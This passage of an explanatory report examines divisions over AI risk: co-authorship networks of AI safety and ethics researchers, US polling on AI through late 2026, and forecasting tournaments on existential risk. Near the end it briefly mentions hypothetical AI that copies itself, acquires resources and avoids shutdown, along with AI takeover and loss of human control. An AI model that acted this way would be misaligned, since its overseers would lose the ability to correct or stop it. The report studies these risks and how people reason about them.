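| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

Fewer than a tenth of the papers are mixed, but just over half of the authors in the network are.

### Homophily in a network of six people

Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal work on safety, while Dee, Eve and Fay work on ethics. Ann, Bob and Cal have all written with one another. Eve has written with both Dee and Fay, and Cal has written with Dee.

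That makes six ties, and only the one between Cal and Dee joins researchers from different fields, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%. Three of the four ties that involve a safety researcher are between two safety researchers (75%), and two of the three that involve an ethics researcher are between two ethics researchers (67%). Both figures are lower than 83% because the tie between Cal and Dee is counted in each group's figure but only once in the total.

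The real author network has almost the same proportions. In the paper network, each point is a paper, and a tie joins two papers that share an author.

| Share of ties within one field | Six-person example | Real authors | Real papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 83% | 83.1% | 71.2% |
| Ties involving safety | 75% | 73.5% | 46.5% |
| Ties involving ethics | 67% | 68.2% | 61.6% |

Papers mix more than people do because an author who writes about both subjects joins papers on both sides.

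The 83% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of race and gender in computer science, makes the same comparison with chance. It found strong homophily by race but, unlike some earlier research, none by gender, possibly because the earlier studies didn't properly account for the network's structure.

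Roytburg and Miller compared their network with 1,000 random versions and found that the homophily was very unlikely to be due to chance. They don't report the random versions' homophily, but their other percentages imply that if the same authors had kept the same number of ties and formed them without regard to field, about 51% of ties would have been within a field and 49% between safety and ethics. The actual share between safety and ethics was 17%, about a third of that.

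The method produces some of this gap because the papers two people write together also help determine their labels. Suppose everybody writes three papers, a coin toss decides whether each is about safety or ethics, and each person gets the label that fits most of their papers. If two people share a safety paper, each has a 75% chance of a safety label, since they would get an ethics label only if both their other papers were about ethics. Their labels will match 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), even though nobody chose a partner by field. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. A cleaner test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the other.

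Large teams could also distort the result. A paper with n authors creates n(n − 1)/2 ties, so one paper with 20 authors creates as many ties as 190 two-author papers.

### Where the mixed authors went

Roytburg and Miller write that more than four out of five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but their own definitions rule this out. A pure safety author's papers contain only safety keywords, so anyone who has co-written one of them has a safety-only paper and can't be a pure ethics author. In a network of pure authors alone, every collaboration would therefore be within one field, giving 100% homophily. Any collaboration between the fields must involve at least one mixed author.

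The published percentages fit together almost exactly if 47% of ties join two safety authors, 36% join two ethics authors and 17% cross between the fields. Those shares total 100%, which leaves no ties for a mixed category. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have counted each mixed author, a group that makes up half the network, as either safety or ethics, presumably whichever was closer to the author's score.

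An author whose keywords are 60% about safety would then count as a safety researcher, the same as one who never mentions ethics. The 83.1% is therefore the share of ties between people who lean the same way. The share of ties between two authors who each write about only one subject must be lower, and probably much lower because mixed authors tend to have written more papers. But a single ethics keyword is enough to make a safety researcher "mixed", so the network probably has fewer people who seriously work on both subjects than the 51% suggests.

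### How many steps apart they are

People who have never written together may still share a co-author. In the six-person example, Ann is four steps from Fay, through Cal, Dee and Eve. Cal and Dee are the brokers because every route between the two sides passes through them.

Roytburg and Miller looked for brokers in the real network by finding the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. They compared the results with two kinds of random network. In one, they kept every tie but shuffled the safety and ethics labels. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but changed who those co-authors were.

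| | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics paths that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Safety–ethics paths that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs who can reach each other within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% | Not reported |

The top 1%, about 46 people, are on 58.0% of the paths between the two fields, but they are still on 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random. They have so many co-authors that they connect almost any two groups, and the division between safety and ethics adds only about five percentage points. The figure is much lower in the rewired network because real researchers cluster more than randomly linked ones do. Those clusters could be universities, countries or narrow specialisms, so shuffling the labels is the better test of a division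 between safety and ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is unusually fragile, but on their figures it is no more fragile than chance would make it. When they removed the 100 authors with the most co-authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero in the real network and in both kinds of random network. When they removed 200 authors, the share for the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties.

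About a fifth fewer safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps than with shuffled labels (16.9% compared with 21.5%). This may overstate the gap. Shuffling labels should give roughly the average for all pairs, and Roytburg and Miller report 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors. If the two groups were about the same size, the average would be 18%, and the shortfall would be about 7%. The shuffled figure may be higher because the shuffle gave labels to well-connected mixed authors whom the 16.9% leaves out.

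Ethics researchers are less likely to reach each other within five co-authorship steps (15.0%) than to reach a safety researcher (16.9%). Within seven steps, 33.8% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with an average of 34.8% for pairs in the same field, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Researchers strongly favour co-authors from their own side, but the two sides belong to one loosely connected network.

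### What counts as safety research

Roytburg and Miller guaranteed that they would find two categories by choosing two lists of keywords. They placed every paper on a line between ethics and safety, so they couldn't have found, for example, that the field has five communities or that it divides mainly between universities and companies.

The keyword lists are also broad. The ethics list includes "copyright" and "misinformation". The safety list includes "interpretability", "jailbreaking" and "validation", so a safety author in this network may never have thought much about extinction.

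Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found that much published safety research is ordinary engineering. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that ended in November 2023, and sorted the risks these papers address into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify an image. The rarest was "undesirable behavior", which includes systems that resist correction and the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. The search method partly explains these results, since they searched for variations of the word "robust" and left out online forums. But the review is good evidence that researchers who publish work labeled as safety don't necessarily expect a catastrophe.

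Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of peer review, to avoid counting papers twice. That is reasonable, but safety researchers publish a lot of their newest work as preprints. The study may therefore miss many of the people most worried about superintelligence, along with any papers they have written with ethics researchers.

Some social-science PhD students tried the opposite approach in *What holds AI safety together?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. They chose 200 papers by hand, aiming to represent what safety researchers see as the field's main works. Over 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. Company researchers and academics formed distinct clusters, connected by a small group of people with several affiliations, many of whom had moved between universities and companies mid-career. So even within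 safety research, a few people provide many of the connections, which the dispute with AI ethics can't explain. Readers objected that 200 papers were too few, and one pointed out that a single fellowship programme had contributed to about 185 papers.

### Whether they discuss each other's work

Researchers can learn from each other without writing papers together, so *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the text of papers. It covered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety, this time including preprints, up to July 2025. In this sample, 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

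They also had a language model give each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field and one for how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They used the scores to sort the papers into four groups.

| Group | What the papers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Neither engage with the other field nor combine its concerns with their own | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Combine concerns from both fields but hardly discuss the other field's positions | 72 |
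| Critical bridging | Engage with the other field and combine its concerns with their own | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Engage with the other field mainly to reject its approach | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, which is consistent with two separate fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but low scores can't show intent. Someone who writes about noisy images, for example, has no particular reason to discuss wrongful arrests. The scores for the other three groups are also somewhat subjective. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores.

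Only 32 of these papers, fewer than 1%, were confrontational, although ethics papers were more than four times as likely to be confrontational as safety papers. This count may understate hostility between the researchers, since people write more politely in journals and conference papers than on social media, which the study didn't cover.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found more common ground than the co-authorship figures might suggest. Both fields study how to explain a system's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they claim to measure, and how governments should oversee AI. The 59 papers that engage with the other field often discuss whose values an AI should follow. Technical papers rarely engage with the other field. About 20% of the papers that don't engage with it are about making systems robust, including against deliberate attacks, but none of the 59 is.

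### Collaboration and belief

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is sometimes write together. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, for example, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Thomas Dietterich among its authors. It wasn't a conference paper, so it isn't in Roytburg and Miller's network. Researchers may also agree but never write together, perhaps because they work in different departments. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the argument over whether extinction distracts from present harms helps keep the fields separate, but a list of co-authors can't show why people didn't collaborate.

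Roytburg and Miller's study also can't show whether the fields are moving apart, because they calculated homophily for the whole period at once, even though the number of papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

None of these studies records when authors expect AGI or how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether someone works on safety or ethics is a poor guide to either. A safety researcher who works on noisy data may share Yann LeCun's doubts about LLMs. LeCun's work on world models is about neither safety nor ethics, and Daniel Kokotajlo publishes his forecasts online, so a network built from conference papers on safety and ethics is a poor way to measure how far apart their camps are. AI Impacts surveys published authors, so someone could check whether people who expect AGI soon tend to write with others who do, if the respondents agreed to that use of their answers.

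## How public opinion has divided

The evidence on how far the public has divided over AI comes from opinion polls. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put the same questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the US. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that the experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to benefit the country.

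| Share who gave each answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
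| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | About 60% |

On some questions, the experts were as pessimistic as the public or more so. They were almost twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), and about as worried about false information and bias. The two groups differ mainly in what they expect to gain from AI. These questions don't show which group worries more about extinction.

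Pew recruited its experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, including some on ethics, a field that critics have faulted AI Impacts for leaving out. The results cover only the experts who replied, most of whom were men. Of the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. If half the sample had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%.

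The public has also grown warier of AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025. In 2025, another 38% were equally concerned and excited, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Since most of those who were not mainly concerned had mixed feelings, the public does not appear to have split into two opposing camps.

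### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest and the heads of three AI companies backed a slower pace of development. A four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September asked 1,277 US adults about slowing AI development. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The remaining third weren't sure or didn't answer.

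From 24 to 28 September, the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 US adults about the current pace of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought the pace was too fast, about a quarter thought it was right and 8% thought it was too slow.

Public First, a London research firm, polled over 12,000 people for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September, with more than 2,000 in each of six countries. Respondents had to choose whether developers should pause to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, or carry on, because the benefits could be large. Digi24, a Romanian news channel, reports that support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, with the US, Canada, France and Spain in between. Between 30% and 40%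 in each country wanted developers to carry on.

A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a pause, so these results don't all measure the same opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll of 2,051 US adults from 16–18 September. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and most said the US must develop AI faster than China does. The US would find that hard to do while slowing down, unless China slowed down too.

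When pollsters make people choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries, a majority usually chooses safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. The wording probably raised the share choosing safety, because few people will say they are against "responsible" development.

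Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that the six-country results fit the classic pattern of a technology panic, in which people have felt little harm so far but fear the future. He noted that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents seldom or never used AI, and he expects their fear to fade with experience. American evidence so far doesn't favour that prediction. Chatbot use has grown substantially in recent years, and worry has grown too. Adults under 50 are more likely than older people to use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Yet in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Frequent users may still be happier with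 AI than other people their own age, which would partly support Chilson's argument.

### Are Democrats and Republicans moving apart?

For several years worry about AI differed little by party, though Republicans were slightly more worried. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Pew had also found Republicans more concerned since 2021. By June 2025 the difference had disappeared, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026).

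Democrats are now clearly the more worried party. The best evidence comes from the polling firm YouGov, which compared concern about AI causing the end of humanity in 2023 and in September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives these figures:

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

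Conservatives were initially more worried than liberals by three points, but liberals were later more worried by 17. The change came from liberals growing more worried, as conservatives' views barely moved.

Polls about AI's speed show a slightly different pattern. YouGov (2026) asked about it in early May and asked a similar question roughly three weeks later.

| Say AI is moving too fast | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
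|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 1,549 | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 1,604 | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

Here the Democrats' figure hardly changed and the Republicans' fell. Republican voters may have followed President Trump, who dismissed the warnings as a hoax in mid-September. But AP-NORC recruits respondents and words its question differently, which may explain part of the drop.

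The size of the party gap also depends on how serious a worry the pollster asks about. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Two months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious". These results could both be true even if the parties didn't split over the summer, because the Wisconsin figure combines mild and severe worry, and severe worry may already have been more common among Democrats.

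The parties still agree on some questions. The table combines AP-NORC's results, for which the Russian news agency Interfax gives party figures, with those of an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes the second poll, which surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October.

| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
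|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for government | AP-NORC | 86% | 82% |
| Protecting American workers should be a high priority | AP-NORC | 82% | 78% |
| Competing with other countries should be a high priority | AP-NORC | 36% | 63% |
| AI is bad for society | ABC | 63% | 47% |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC | 40% | 24% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | ABC | 66% | 36% |
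| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | ABC | 80% | 54% |

The widest partisan gaps are on inequality, foreign competition and regulation, which the parties argued about long before ChatGPT. The narrowest are on protecting workers and on human control of AI, the subject closest to the warnings about superintelligence. Some of the partisan division over AI therefore probably reflects older disagreements.

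Republicans also disagree among themselves. In the Politico poll, Trump's 2024 voters split almost evenly, with 44% for a pause and 40% for carrying on. Kamala Harris's voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, according to *Poll* (2026) in The Blaze, a conservative outlet. DiMaggio and colleagues expected conflict between groups when each group agrees internally, but Trump's voters don't agree on a pause. Digi24 reports that caution mostly crossed party lines in Canada and the European countries.

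Republicans seemed much more supportive of a pause when Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with majorities among Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%). Data for Progress and the bill's sponsors are progressive, so the pollster may have described the bill favorably. Politico also reminded respondents what they would give up, which usually lowers support. Republican support might not last if Trump campaigned against the bill.

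### AI in the midterm elections

Neither party had won the public's trust on AI before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that Republicans had a small lead on handling AI in a September New York Times/Siena poll. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In the October ABC poll, the Democrats led by 26% to 19%, but 49% trusted neither.

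Polls can hide that distrust. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, leaving only about 3% who could have answered "neither". Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that even among people who identify with a party, only about half told AP-NORC that their own side would do better.

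Voters had firmer views about data centres. In the ABC poll, 72% opposed a new one in their own community, including 58% of Republicans. People may object because of noise or the environment without having any opinion on superintelligence, so votes won by opposing data centres didn't necessarily come from people who fear extinction. But four days before the election, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

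### How many Americans fear extinction?

Depending on the question, the answer is anywhere from about a sixth of Americans to three-quarters.

| Statement or answer | Date | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 2023 (registered voters) | 76% |
| At least a "moderate" risk that AI will destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
| A "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI | October 2026 | 33% |
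| If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | May–June 2026 | 22% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | September 2026 | 17% |

These results are compatible, because someone can think that AI could eventually threaten humanity, that the risk is moderate, and that Yudkowsky is wrong to say everyone would die. YouGov took the fourth statement from him without naming him, and half of respondents disagreed with it. But a campaigner could cite the first row and an AI company the fourth, and each would be citing a real poll.

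The public's answers are also hard to compare with those of AI researchers, who gave AI Impacts percentages rather than words like "moderate". A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might well call that a moderate risk, or even a high one, given what is at stake. So the public could sound much more alarmed than researchers while believing the risk is about the same. The answers of the 17% who chose "almost certainly" are harder to interpret, since few of them can be planning their lives on that assumption.

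### Whether September's answers will last

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. People who have just read that AI might kill everyone may answer differently when there is less news about the risk.

The public generally wanted caution before that news, though. Balara (2025) reported in December that eight in ten registered voters wanted careful development, while two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. In May 2025, 77% of adults told the Axios Harris poll that companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). The share who think AI is moving too fast was also no higher in September 2026 than in YouGov's polls that spring.

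Reuters and Ipsos asked one question often enough to show the effect of the news more directly. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That was the highest since they began asking in March, but a three-point rise could easily be chance in a poll with a three-point margin of error.

Extinction may be different, because most people had probably given it little thought before it became news. YouGov's comparison has only two dates, so it can't show whether liberals became more worried gradually over three years or suddenly in September. Polls that reinterview the same people are better at detecting such changes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 US citizens about AI in February and March 2026 and interviewed 1,241 of them again in June and July. Both rounds came before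 September, so a third could show how many respondents in each party the news persuaded.

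## What happened when the camps were brought together to debate

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had groups of people who disagreed about AI risk spend weeks or months on one another's arguments, and their views hardly converged. Talking should have brought them closer together if they disagreed because each side knew something the other had missed, which might be why Narayanan and Kokotajlo disagree.

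### Four months of persuasion

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Roughly half were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in past tournaments. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first forecast alone, then worked with others from their own group, and then joined mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each team read another team's arguments.

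The institute could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so it rewarded things it could measure sooner, such as accurate short-term forecasts, written arguments that improved other people's forecasts, and good predictions of what the other participants would say.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

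| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% (nuclear experts) | 0.074% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But the ratios were similar, with the AI experts' risk estimate about eight times the superforecasters' and the nuclear experts' about seven times. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement about AI may be a more general disagreement about how fragile humanity is.

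Members of each group disagreed among themselves. Most of the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, and some superforecasters' answers differed by many orders of magnitude.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that "neither side materially moved the other's views" over four months. They consider this puzzling if participants weighed the evidence as probability theory recommends, but less so if people mostly look for support for what they already believe, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. They also note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

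The first of those facts need not indicate bias, because someone who expects superhuman AI in the 2040s should give a low risk for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The overestimates are better evidence of bias, but they don't show which side was right about AI.

The format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement recalled slow written exchanges with teammates they knew only by username. One thought that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, doubted that a couple of months was enough, because many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before and had a dozen other questions to discuss.

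The experts weren't a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the tournament partly compared members of a movement that worries about extinction with people outside it. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Researchers who thought the subject was silly probably wouldn't spend four months on it, so the experts' 3% estimate may be higher than a typical AI researcher would have given in the same tournament.

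The results so far give little reason to trust one group's judgement over the other's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

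### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and a single subject. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, this time by video call as well as in writing.

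Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts on AI or related subjects. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts. The institute found them through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The camps forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. That definition is stricter than AI Impacts' question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, because it excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive and fairly rich.

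| Median forecast | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the five-point fall had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The institute had also picked people for how strongly they disagreed, and people picked for extreme answers often give slightly milder ones when asked again.

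Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had simply failed to understand each other, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. That makes missing information a poor explanation for their disagreement, at least if the information can be passed on in a few dozen hours. But most of the sceptics were good general forecasters, not AI researchers, so the study doesn't show how eight weeks of debate would affect prominent figures who disagree about AI risk, such as LeCun and Yudkowsky.

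### What a crux is worth

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their views on the larger dispute. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030, so that people wouldn't have to wait until 2100 to learn something.

Many dramatic questions are useless as cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who thinks there is a 3% chance of AI doom and a 15% chance of a serious cyberattack with at least a hundred casualties before 2030. If she would still put the chance of doom at 3% after such an attack, the question is useless as a crux for her.

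The institute calls the expected change in one person's belief the "value of information". A simple way to calculate it is

expected change = P(C) × |P(U given C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U given not C) − P(U)|

C means that the answer to the crux is yes, and U is the ultimate question of whether AI causes an existential catastrophe. In one of the institute's examples, a concerned person starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe and gives C a 20% chance. Their probability of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% if C happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The expected change is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points. The institute's score uses a different formula, which compares learning the answer to the crux with consulting an oracle that reveals whether AI will cause a catastrophe. On that scale, a question like this is worth roughly 5–10% of the oracle. At least half the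 participants in each group had a question that good.

The answer to a question can change both people's minds without bringing their views any closer, so the institute also calculated a "value of discrimination", the expected change in the gap between their views. In an example with invented numbers, the question is whether testers will find a dangerous ability in AI by 2030. The concerned person thinks this is 40% likely and the sceptic 10%.

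| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If testers find the ability | 34% | 5.5% | 28.5 points |
| If they don't | 19% | 0.5% | 18.5 points |

If the true chance of finding it is 25%, halfway between their forecasts, the gap will average 21 points after the test, three fewer than now. All of that narrowing comes from their different expectations about the test. If both had put the chance of finding it at 25% from the start, their overall forecasts would already have been 21 points apart, and the average gap would have stayed there. So a short-term question can be expected to bring two people closer only if they disagree about its answer now, unless one of the possible answers would reverse which of them has the higher forecast.

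In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI, which helps to explain why learning the answers to their cruxes would do so little to narrow their disagreement. The most useful crux was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without help. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, the answer would cut the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

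The figure is an average over both possible answers, and the participants were guessing how they would react to events that hadn't happened. A real demonstration might change their minds more than they expected. The figure also covers only one question, and several related findings could have a larger effect together. The institute didn't ask how the answers were linked, so it couldn't calculate their combined effect.

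The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that had harmfully sought power. Theoretical arguments didn't usually persuade sceptics, but they said real demonstrations would move them. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes for both groups, though they take up much of the public argument.

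Another informative crux was whether a person's own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would take a change of mind among colleagues they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though it could be simple conformity. Either way, an argument may have more effect if a person's own side accepts it first.

### The next thousand years

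The two groups barely disagreed about whether very capable AI would arrive this century. The Forecasting Research Institute defined "powerful AI" as AI that beats people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of existing by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%.

Using the formula from the first section, dividing each group's p(doom) by its probability of powerful AI gives the concerned group about a 23% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, and the sceptics about 0.13%. The calculation is rough because it mixes medians from separate questions, but almost none of the gap in p(doom) comes from doubts that powerful AI will arrive by 2100.

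The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do that much damage, and that many less common tasks would still need people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

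Their answers were much closer when the institute asked about more kinds of harm over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several bad outcomes in the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The two groups do agree here, but on a question that combines outcomes of very different severity and timing. A world where billions of people are miserable could still recover, and a sceptic who expects harm centuries from now has little reason to support a pause in AI development soon.

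The two camps' forecasts rested on different ideas about who had the burden of proof. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence before they would expect human extinction within a few decades. The concerned participants started from the extinction of mammoths and other large animals after a more intelligent species arrived, so they thought human survival was the outcome that needed explaining. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several steps, such as the argument that increasingly capable AI would lead to a loss of human control. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for prediction. Both starting points are reasonable, and no test due by 2030 will show which one fits AI.

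Many sceptics still thought their own figures were worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. People who agree with that don't need to settle on a p(doom) before deciding what to do. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, is a peer-reviewed account of the project.

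### Agreement between well-known opponents

People who have argued in public for years sometimes find more common ground than the institute's volunteers did. In June 2025, Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated for 72 minutes on Bankless' podcast *LIMITLESS*. That November, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* published a joint statement of common ground in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something like the superhuman AI in *AI 2027* existed, and that such an AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that companies should be more open about what they build, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

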